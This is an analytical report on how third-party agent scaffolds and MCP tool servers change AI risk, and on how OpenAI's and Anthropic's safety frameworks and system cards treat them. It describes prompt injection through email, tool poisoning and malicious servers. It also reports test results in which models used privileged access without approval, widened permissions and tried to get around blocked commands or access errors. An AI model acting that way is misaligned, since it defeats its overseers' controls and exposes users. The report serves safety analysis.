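# Third-party agent scaffolds and tools in AI safety review: what developers test and who is responsible

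## What gets added to a model after its safety review

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) test each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior before releasing it. Customers can then access the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and put it inside a scaffold that the developer did not write and may never have seen. Does the developers' testing account for such scaffolds? How much do they change the risk, and who is responsible for that change?

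### A small firm's assistant

Take an invented furniture importer with six employees. The firm pays a developer for access to a frontier model through the API. It downloads an open-source agent framework, which is a ready-made scaffold, and adds four things:

- a mail tool, meaning a function that reads and sends messages from the firm's address
- a connection to a freight-tracking service that another company runs
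- memory, meaning notes that the scaffold stores and puts back before the model in later sessions
- a timer that starts the assistant every hour, whether or not anyone has asked for anything

Setting up an agent doesn't take a specialist. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, a tutorial for one open-source agent, requires little more than an Anthropic API key, a phone with WhatsApp, some comfort with a terminal and "a machine that stays on".

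At two o'clock the timer fires. A customer has written to ask where order 4417 is.

1. The scaffold builds the prompt. It puts in the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the notes from earlier sessions and a line that tells the model to check the inbox.
2. The model returns a request to read new mail, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments. Nothing has happened yet. The scaffold runs the mail tool, then sends the model everything from the first prompt again with the customer's message added.
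3. The model returns a request to look up order 4417. The scaffold passes it to the freight service and adds the answer to the conversation: the container is late and will arrive on Thursday.
4. The model returns a request to send the customer a reply. The scaffold sends it and reports success.
5. The model returns a request to save a note that order 4417 is due on Thursday. The scaffold writes the note to a file on the firm's computer.
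6. The model returns ordinary text with no tool request in it, and the loop stops. At three o'clock the timer fires again, and the new prompt contains the note.

That makes five calls to the API and four actions, and nobody at the firm has looked at any of them. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The builder's program repeats the cycle as long as the model's answers end in a tool request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labor in five steps, the third of which is executing code "on the application side".

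The assistant's memory consists of saved notes that are added to its prompt, while the model itself stays the same. If the assistant saves a wrong delivery date at two o'clock, the mistake comes back at three with no customer or employee repeating it. Anthropic publishes a standard format for a memory tool and leaves it to the builder's application to store and fetch the notes. The timer is an ordinary feature too. OpenClaw, the agent in the tutorial, starts a turn every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login). According to the overview *OpenClaw*, the agent keeps its memory as plain text files on the user's own machine.

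### How the Model Context Protocol connects a tool

The importer did not have to write special software to connect to the freight service, because both sides use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. The July 2026 release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month of MCP's main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads don't show how many agents are running, but the standard is clearly in wide use.

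Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application around the model, which in the example is the importer's scaffold. A server is a program that offers tools, which in the example is the freight company's program. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so if the importer adds a second outside service, the host creates a second client.

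The client first asks the server for its list of tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally defines the tool's arguments. The host then merges the lists from all its servers into one catalog and gives it to the model, so the freight company's words become part of the model's input. OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message, which is also where it advises builders to put their own instructions about when to use each tool. A description can therefore work as an instruction, and a hostile author can exploit this in an attack known as tool poisoning.

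When the model returns a request to track order 4417, the host intercepts it, finds the server that offers the tool and sends that server the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result to the host, which adds it to the conversation. In this example the server is on the freight company's machines, but it could also be on the importer's own computer.

The freight company does not receive that conversation. The Model Context Protocol is designed to keep the full history with the host and to prevent one server from seeing into another. But the model writes the arguments for each tool call, and it can include anything in its context, such as the customer's letter. OpenAI warns builders that a malicious server can extract sensitive data from whatever enters the model's context, and advises them to connect only to servers they trust.

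Trusting a server at the start may not be enough, because its list of tools can change. The server may notify the client of a change, and the client then fetches the new list. Anthropic's *MCP connector* warns that a server "can change its tools at any time" and offers an optional beta feature that lets builders pin the list, so that the model keeps receiving the descriptions the builder first saw. Pinning freezes only the descriptions, so the server's operator can still rewrite the code behind them.

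The Model Context Protocol also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny tool calls (the rule is a SHOULD, not a MUST). When the importer runs on its timer at three in the morning, nobody is there to ask. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, which would let a host ask for approval only where it matters. But Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post that these labels are hints, and a client must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a label is missing, the default is to assume that the tool may change things and that the change may be destructive.

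### What the developer can see from its side of the API

Each call to the API includes the conversation so far and a description of every tool in the catalog. The customer's letter, the freight company's answer and the note about Thursday therefore all reach the model developer's computers as text.

The developer does not receive the code that runs the tool. Anthropic tells builders that its model, Claude, receives only the schema they supply and the result they return, never their implementation. Code on the importer's computer determines whether the mail tool can write to one customer or to the whole address book, and the developer can't tell which unless the description mentions a limit. The result is also whatever the scaffold returns. One of OpenAI's code samples includes a stand-in mail function that prints the message, sends nothing and returns the status "sent". Through the API, OpenAI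 would see no difference between this function and a working mail tool.

Some other facts about the importer's assistant are hard to learn from the traffic. A call triggered by the timer has the same form as one triggered by an employee, though the wording may reveal the difference. A tool that the host fetched from an MCP server can appear in the request as an ordinary tool definition that doesn't show who runs the server. Notes that the scaffold stores but does not put into a prompt stay on the firm's disk.

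A second arrangement lets the developer see more. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer to contact MCP servers themselves. The builder puts the server's address into the API request, and the developer's own system fetches the tool list, makes the calls and feeds the results to the model. The address, arguments and outputs therefore all pass through the developer's systems. Anthropic keeps the data exchanged with these servers under its standard retention policy, even for customers who have zero data retention for other features. By default, OpenAI asks for the builder's approval before it shares any data with a remote server, but the builder can turn this off with a single setting, and OpenAI states that it has not verified the servers. A developer may also hold the text of a conversation without having looked at it, and in either arrangement it cannot see what the freight company does with an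 order number after receiving it.

### Capability, conduct and exposure

The importer's additions can change risk in three ways, which are worth keeping apart because they call for different tests.

Tools can add capability, meaning what the system can do. Anthropic's documentation gives a simple example: a model can describe sending an email, but it needs a tool to send one. A third-party scaffold doesn't always add more capability than the developer's own. Anthropic optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain tool formats, and reports that Claude calls those tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than it does with custom equivalents. An outside builder who invents new formats may therefore get less out of the model than its developer did.

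Conduct is how the model behaves with the abilities it has. Anthropic tells builders that they can use the system prompt to steer how readily Claude calls MCP tools. With the same model and mail tool, the importer should therefore expect more unsupervised mail if it writes "answer every customer without asking us" than if it writes "prepare drafts for us to check". Some evidence suggests that the surrounding software also affects security. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven applications, six of them running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and report that security outcomes differed between applications. Part of that difference comes from the applications' own filters and approval dialogs, so the result reflects the whole system rather than the model's conduct alone.

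Exposure is what the system can reach and what can reach it. Once the importer connects the inbox, anyone who knows the firm's address can send text to the model. That text may contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the model reads that the model follows as if its user had given it. Exposure can also change after the builder has finished. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the public MCP registry, found 370 servers that had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registered name, about 4% of the servers with more than one published version. Many of these moves may be ordinary changes of hosting company, but the protocol does not notify installed clients of any move.

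Exposure, conduct and capability interact. A hidden instruction to forward the firm's invoices does harm only if it reaches the model, the model follows it and the mail tool can send attachments. A builder can therefore lower the risk by limiting any one of the three. The importer could leave the inbox connected but let the assistant only write drafts. Anthropic similarly advises builders of read-only assistants to disable tools that write or delete.

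### The review, and four questions about it

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its strongest models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and on the safeguards it will apply. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer does a model-level review, which assesses the model before others build on it, in configurations that the developer or its invited testers choose. The testers may give the model their own tools and scaffold to draw out the most it can do, which is called elicitation.

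No review could have covered the importer's exact combination of mail tool, freight server, notes and timer, and it would be unreasonable to expect one to. There is a decent argument that the developer doesn't need to test it. If testers try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, they find something near the upper limit of what it can do, and a six-person furniture firm is unlikely to exceed that. The strength of this argument depends on how good the test scaffolds are and how long the result holds as outside scaffolds improve. Even at its best, the argument covers only capability. It doesn't address how the model behaves under the importer's instructions or who can write to the importer's inbox.

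The complaint that safety review has a "blind spot" for third-party scaffolds is too vague to be right or wrong, but it contains at least four empirical questions.

- Do the frameworks mention scaffolds that someone other than the developer builds? The published texts can answer this, although a developer may mention a risk and do little about it.
- Do the tests include such scaffolds, or anything that resembles them? Here the main record is the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards.
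- Does anyone watch them after release? The developer has the API traffic, the importer has whatever its scaffold logs, and the freight company knows what its own server did. It is possible that none of them is looking.
- Does anyone have a duty to act? Contracts and laws may place one on the developer, on the importer, on the freight company or on the volunteers who wrote the open-source scaffold, and the party that has the duty may not be the one that can see the problem.

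## What developers' safety frameworks say about scaffolds built by others

Twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses all twelve on 65 criteria, reports that emerging legislation treats them as a way to hold companies to account. Even a brief mention of scaffolds in a framework may therefore matter more than its drafters expected.

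OpenAI mentions scaffolds in its safety framework and acknowledges that better ones may appear after its tests. Anthropic's current policy doesn't mention scaffolds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated April 2025, which OpenAI has said it will replace. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced a new model's classification on September 1, 2026, still linked to the April 2025 version.

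### OpenAI's promise to test with the best available scaffolds

The Preparedness Framework covers severe harms, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model, and a Critical threshold, at which it needs them even during development. If the furniture importer's assistant mailed the firm's invoices to a stranger, the harm would be far too small for the framework to cover, though OpenAI says that its wider safety work also deals with smaller harms.

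Under Section 3.1, OpenAI's tests of a model's abilities should approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. So the testers run the model at its most capable settings and use a version that hardly ever refuses, since a refusal could hide an ability that a determined attacker would unlock. They also use "the best presently-available scaffolds".

OpenAI doesn't specify to whom these scaffolds must be available, but it would be strange to leave out open-source ones, since an attacker can easily download a public scaffold and probably can't get OpenAI's internal one. OpenAI also says that testers should adjust their effort to the access outsiders will have, such as by fine-tuning models whose weights it releases. API customers can attach any tools they like, so by the same logic the tests should assume an attacker has good tools.

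"Best" is harder to define, because a scaffold that is excellent at finding software flaws may be poor at planning laboratory work. OpenAI doesn't commit to comparing several scaffolds or to publishing which ones it rejected, although its guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations describes selecting the right "harness" (another word for scaffold) as crucial.

### Why one test gives only a lower bound

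In section 3.1, OpenAI says it treats any one-time elicitation of a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

OpenAI sets test scores in advance that would indicate a given level of capability, and calls them indicative thresholds. Suppose it decides that solving half of a set of hacking tasks indicates High capability. Its best scaffold gets a new model to 42%, so OpenAI releases the model without the High safeguards. Eight months later, an outside developer publishes a scaffold that gets the same model to 55%. The 42% was a valid lower bound on what the model could do, but the model had been capable of passing the threshold since the day of its release.

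OpenAI's decision is less mechanical than this. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that advises on deployment, weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper studies when automated tests leave doubt. The group might well ask for one after a score of 42%.

OpenAI promises to incorporate the uncertainty into its assessments, and to watch for changes in elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". It doesn't say how large the uncertainty is, when it will reassess, or who will do the watching. Because the promise is only to reassess *evaluations*, OpenAI could respond to a better scaffold by improving the test for its next model without rerunning that test on the model customers already use. It may rerun the test anyway, but section 3.1 doesn't require it to.

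### Which deployments the framework covers

Section 3.2 deals with when OpenAI must do an assessment at all. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. (A Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could come about in a deployment and what protects against it.) OpenAI gives four examples:

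- a frontier model that it plans to release
- an agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including a significant agent that OpenAI uses only internally
- a significant change in the conditions of an existing deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features
- an update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

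All of these examples are normally things that OpenAI does itself. If it added a mailbox, long-term memory and an hourly timer to ChatGPT, that could count as a significant new feature and trigger an assessment. When the importer adds them to the same model through the API, none of the examples applies, even though the resulting system may be just as capable.

The list is only illustrative, and the general rule doesn't specify whose deployment it means. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. Under section 4.2, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will also check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A third-party scaffold that defeated a safeguard should trigger this review, but someone has to notice the failure first. A scaffold that made the model much more capable without breaking any safeguard might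 not trigger it.

The Preparedness Framework doesn't contain a narrow trigger for review, such as a public scaffold beating OpenAI's own test results by a stated amount. A trigger like this seems quite feasible, whereas a rule that treated every customer's new agent as a covered deployment would be unworkable because OpenAI would have to review too many ordinary business agents.

### Capability thresholds that already assume tools

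Two of OpenAI's Critical thresholds explicitly describe a model with tools. A model reaches the Critical level in biology if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model meets one of the two criteria for Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention.

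These definitions have affected how OpenAI classifies its models. In September 2026 it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level because Astra could do this work "with the right tools and access". OpenAI therefore counted an ability that depends on a suitable scaffold as an ability of the model.

That seems the right approach. The biological threshold depends on what would happen if somebody connected the equipment, so if a customer's laboratory software later completes a cycle that OpenAI's test setup could not, the result shows that the model was already over the threshold. For these thresholds, third-party scaffolds are therefore both a source of risk and a source of evidence about whether the original classification was correct, but the framework has no regular way of collecting that evidence.

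OpenAI's tests do involve some tools. Its example of a biological evaluation tests whether the system can work directly with relevant tools, such as those for ordering precursor materials online. Readers would need to check the system cards for which scaffolds the testers used with recent models.

### Two safeguard claims that a customer can undo

To release a model that reaches a High threshold, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Table 3 of the Preparedness Framework lists claims that could help show this. Some concern malicious users, and others concern misaligned models, meaning models that cause harm through their own actions without a user intending it. Two of the claims about misaligned models depend heavily on the scaffold.

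One, called System Architecture, is the claim that the model can't cause the harm because it "lacks access to output channels or mechanisms to persist". OpenAI's suggestions include limits on internet access and other tools, credentials, the file system, and persistence or stored state. The importer could get around most of these limits in an afternoon. Its mail tool is an output channel, the mailbox password is a credential, the notes are stored state, and the timer is a mechanism to persist.

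The claim can be true of a product whose scaffold OpenAI controls, but not in general of a model sold through its API, because each customer decides what to connect to the model. A safety case that was sound for a closed chat application would need a different argument for the API, even if the model were identical.

The other claim, Lack of Autonomous Capability, is that the model can't carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI would support it with tests of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them. But many ordinary parts of a scaffold improve this ability. Notes let a model resume work after its context has filled up, and a loop that detects errors lets it try again. A model that loses track of its task after twenty steps in the test setup may keep going much longer in someone else's scaffold.

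Any claim by OpenAI that a model *cannot* do something also has a logical problem, because it requires a rough upper bound on the model's abilities and elicitation gives only a lower bound (Section 3.1). A developer can narrow the gap by testing hard and leaving a generous margin, but claims of inability are the most vulnerable to progress in scaffolds.

A third claim, on oversight, would partly hold. OpenAI suggests that the system could require a person to approve an agent's actions and log them in a database that nobody can edit. A customer's scaffold may do neither. OpenAI can still run automated monitors over the text that passes through its API, but it can't tell from that text what the customer's code did with a request, as with the importer's mail tool.

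How much this matters depends on which claims and safeguards OpenAI relies on. It calls the claims potential and the safeguards illustrative. One or more claims may be enough to address a given route to harm, so the case for an API model could rest on training the model to behave well and monitoring its use, without mentioning architecture. For the strongest models, the inability claim may be irrelevant. Astra can find and exploit flaws without a person guiding each step, so nobody could plausibly argue that it lacks autonomous capability in that field.

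In its guidelines for High cyber capability, OpenAI calls for safeguards against misuse in external deployment and safeguards against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment". A customer's agent is an external deployment, so these guidelines cover a customer who misuses the model but don't mention a misaligned model in a well-meaning customer's scaffold. A separate table on research topics partly covers that case. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as a response to the risk of long-range autonomy, for any model with High or Critical capabilities, and doesn't limit the report to internal use.

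### OpenAI's second framework, written for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists alongside its Preparedness Framework, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets a lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers more kinds of risk, including loss of control. Its definition of loss of control covers conduct as distinct from capability, including autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

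Section 2.3 repeats the lower-bound principle and explicitly mentions scaffolds. Because progress in scaffolding can add uncertainty, OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound. The section goes a little further than the Preparedness Framework by adding that OpenAI incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The section doesn't specify how large these margins are, but gives an example. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out.

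This is probably the most useful kind of margin. Nobody knows how good next year's scaffolds will be, so any fixed percentage would be a guess. Requiring proof of safety at least makes the developer err on the side of caution. The weakness is that "unable to rule out" leaves a lot of discretion, since OpenAI could never rule anything out if it took the lower-bound principle literally.

The passage in OpenAI's framework that comes closest to addressing the foreseeable use of third-party scaffolds is in Section 2.5. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and the document must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Obvious conditions to include would be the release of a much better public scaffold or of a popular agent framework that runs without human approval. If OpenAI wrote these down, it would have a list of things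 to look out for after release. But the framework doesn't specify which conditions to record or assign anyone to check whether they have occurred.

The matter comes up again in section 4, which covers updates to a Model Report, the document in which OpenAI records its risk assessment of a model. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a rise in risk from "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems". "Use" here might include anything a customer does with the model, or it might mean only use in OpenAI's systems. "Integrations" refers only to OpenAI's systems on either reading, so it leaves out integrations into other people's systems, which are the ones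 OpenAI knows least about.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. One could argue that a better outside scaffold doesn't require an update, because the weights are the same and, on the lower-bound view, the model had the ability all along. That would be a perverse result, and the broader test of whether the justification still holds ought to prevent it. It would be easier if OpenAI listed outside scaffolds among its examples.

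After release, OpenAI does general monitoring through automated detection, human review and threat intelligence. Under its incident plan, it also accepts reports from users, regulators and the press, and the plan covers activity off OpenAI's own platform. OpenAI could learn of an accident in a customer's agent by any of these routes. But they mostly reveal problems that have already started, which is different from looking for scaffolds that make problems possible.

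### Where OpenAI's revision seems to be heading

OpenAI's changes since the summer of 2026 mainly concern its own systems. The August measures that eWeek described tighten isolation, network access and permissions across OpenAI's research systems. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for structured safety arguments during training and announced that the company was working on a framework to codify them. This focus is understandable given what had gone wrong, but it means that the most active part of the revision concerns models before customers get them.

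OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also covers external deployment. OpenAI evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access", a welcome addition because access is close to what exposure means here. According to the post, OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, and in all deployments where its own staff use them with tools. It does not claim to monitor all external deployments with tools, which include every third-party agent, so oversight of those agents is less certain than oversight of OpenAI's own. Some of those customers may have contracts that prevent OpenAI from keeping or reading their data, which could explain the difference.

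### Anthropic's focus on "product surfaces"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) has no rule about scaffolds and discusses elicitation only in its changelog. The only third-party software it mentions is software that might help someone steal the model's weights.

Anthropic's policy starts from a table of thresholds. For each threshold, the table gives Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither "usage of product surfaces" nor stolen model weights will make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

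Anthropic doesn't define "product surfaces", but elsewhere it contrasts them with internal tools that have fewer restrictions. The phrase presumably means the places where outsiders reach the model, including the Claude applications and the API. On this reading, the furniture importer and a would-be poisoner with a custom research agent both use a product surface every time their scaffolds call the API.

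This wording has an advantage over OpenAI's because it can't go out of date when somebody invents a new kind of agent. Anthropic asks about the outcome, whether people become more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the answer must account for whatever scaffold they use. Anthropic's planned protections also mostly work the same way regardless of the scaffold. For example, its classifiers are automated filters that inspect the text going in and out of the model, whichever program is using it.

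The drawback is that an outside reader can't tell how thoroughly Anthropic must look. A developer could make its strong argument after testing with a mediocre scaffold and still comply with the letter of the policy. The sentence also refers to users who cause harm, and it isn't clear that these include a customer whose agent obeys a stranger's hidden instruction.

Another threshold, which comes closer to addressing exposure, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The systems must also have enough capacity for autonomy and subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a much higher chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic lists this threshold in a column headed "capability or usage threshold". Usage matters here because a government contractor could bring a system closer to the threshold by connecting Claude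 to sensitive networks, without Anthropic changing the model.

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly to systems inside major AI companies for now, and to government and other high-stakes settings later. Its mitigations, which include internal monitoring and code review, have the same focus. The only step aimed directly at arrangements with outside parties is in section 4, which has a designated Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This review might cover a government contractor, but it won't cover a firm that signs up online with a credit card.

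### What Anthropic must report, and when

Section 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In it, Anthropic describes its threat models, the evidence on capabilities and behavior, and its safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

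For third-party scaffolds, the schedule is the best feature of this system. Anthropic discusses models it released months ago again without anyone having to prove that something has changed, so a scaffold that became popular in March could appear in a report in June. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, someone has to decide that a reassessment is needed.

But the list of contents doesn't require Anthropic to discuss how customers have connected its models to scaffolds and tools. The subject could go under "additional relevant factors", which covers anything material to the analysis. The policy also provides for analyses between reports when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. A large improvement in outside scaffolds wouldn't trigger one.

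In its discussion of misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that catastrophic harm from external usage is unlikely compared with internal usage, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". So Anthropic does consider how Claude might misbehave when customers use it, but this claim takes up about one page, while the main claim about reversible threats from internal usage gets roughly six. That division of effort may be sensible for the kind of catastrophe the report covers, because a model that helps to train its successor has chances for sabotage that a freight-tracking assistant will never get.

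### The elicitation rule that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more specific about testing. According to the changelog in version 3.4, the first version, from 2023, called for measures such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and the point of danger. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced these figures with more general duties. Testers had to match the efforts Anthropic expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer.

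The changelog lists no change to these duties in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). That version also kept the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place in time. The current version has a much more limited commitment to delay, and its main text no longer includes the duty to match adversaries' efforts. In place of that duty, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

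The old duty covered third-party scaffolds by implication, since an attacker's efforts include picking a good scaffold. The forward-looking estimate left some margin for scaffolds that didn't exist yet. Anthropic may well still do both, but the loss matters because a specific rule gives people something to check. Anthropic's policy page still records that, after a year under the original policy, the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, which means taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. It is hard to imagine a similar admission under a promise of "significant effort".

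### The frameworks side by side

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name scaffolds? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whose scaffolds? | The "best presently-available"; no owner specified | Not specified | Not specified; covers harm through "product surfaces" |
| Is there a margin for better ones? | Lower-bound principle, with no figure | Lower-bound principle and "safety margins", with no figure | None for scaffolds |
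| What reopens the review? | New or changed OpenAI deployments; evidence that safeguards are failing | Evidence that undermines the risk justification; a six-monthly decision on updates | A report every three to six months; significantly more capable or riskier models |
| Who watches downstream use? | Usage monitoring is a possible safeguard; no role for outside scaffolds | General monitoring and incident teams; no role for outside scaffolds | Threat intelligence; an officer reviews major contracts |

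The other ten companies' policies can't be inferred from this table, though they have some things in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists an intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate a model's full capabilities. Companies also borrow from each other. OpenAI, for example, credits Meta's framework as one influence on its criteria for which risks to track. But METR stresses that each policy is unique. A general intention to elicit full capabilities doesn't settle whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI would reopen a review because of a customer's scaffold, and the answer could differ for each of them. The problem is harder for companies that publish their models' weights, since they may have no API traffic to monitor.

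### Do "the best presently-available scaffolds" already include everyone else's?

OpenAI's wording strengthens the argument that a developer who tests thoroughly enough needn't also test the importer's assistant. The best available scaffold is at least as good as any public one, because public scaffolds are among those available. The Critical thresholds already assume tools, and the lower-bound principle allows for improvement.

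This is a largely convincing account of dangerous capability on the day of the test, provided the testers found the best scaffold for the task. It becomes less convincing over time because OpenAI's duty to reassess is so vague. A developer could fix both problems without reviewing any customer's product.

The argument doesn't extend to how a model behaves. Section 3.1 of the Preparedness Framework is explicitly about "threat actors attempting to misuse the model", so OpenAI tests a version with almost no refusals. This is a sensible way to measure ability. But the released model does refuse things, so the test can't show how it will act or whether its refusals would hold up in someone else's scaffold.

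Exposure fits even less well, because the adversary in section 3.1 is the person using the model. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and the adversary is an outsider, such as the sender of an email.

The frameworks partly cover these risks. OpenAI's safeguards for misaligned models also apply to "subversion by an adversary", which could include prompt injection. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts autonomous theft and extortion as loss of control, but the risk tiers for that category, which OpenAI calls exploratory, mostly measure a model's capabilities. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on the access people give a system. A third-party scaffold can matter under each of these provisions, but none of them requires the developer to examine one.

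Frontier frameworks can reasonably cover catastrophes and leave hijacked mailboxes to ordinary product security, as long as accidents in customers' agents stay small and separate. They might not, because thousands of firms can run the same open-source scaffold with the same model, and a flaw that lets an outsider control one of their agents may work on all of them. Losses that are trivial for one firm could then add up to $1 billion in a single incident, which OpenAI's framework treats as a systemic risk. OpenAI's incident plan would presumably apply once the damage was discovered, but neither company's framework lists widely shared scaffolds among the things to examine beforehand.

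## Which scaffolds were used in the tests behind recent releases

OpenAI has promised to test with the best scaffolds available, and Anthropic has promised to put significant effort into investigating risk. Their system cards for recent models describe some of what they did. Several of the agent tests used the companies' own products, Codex and Claude Code, which are scaffolds for programming.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3. OpenAI published its successor, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17 for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The September results are still informative because OpenAI found that both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. NDTV Profit's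 *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards.

### Tests in the developer's own scaffold

Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's deployment inside the company. It used more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' work in Codex and labeled Astra's behavior on them based on the model's written reasoning. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave an automation broader permissions than the task needed.

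The test was realistic because it used real work, but that work came from OpenAI's staff and was done in OpenAI's scaffold. OpenAI cautions that the results aren't "a direct measure of external deployment safety", because outsiders use the model differently. The 53% is therefore not a reliable forecast for the furniture importer's assistant.

Another test used Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks certain risky commands and can block them. OpenAI tested what each model did just after a command was blocked. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a good result for Astra, but the importer's open-source framework may have nothing like Auto-review.

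A related test is more relevant to other scaffolds because the obstacle, such as an error message denying access, was in the environment. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained Astra on them.

For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also tested the model as an agent in its own product, Claude Code, and in computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 was the most likely to help with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and the least likely to refuse malicious requests.

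On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about dots, its own always-on agents, which run on Astra. A popular public agent such as OpenClaw is also a single piece of software with many users, so testing it shouldn't be much harder than testing dots.

### Safeguards that a new scaffold leaves behind

A developer can put a safeguard in the model's training, in filters on its own servers or in the scaffold. A customer who writes a new scaffold keeps the training and usually the filters, but loses any safeguards that were in the old scaffold.

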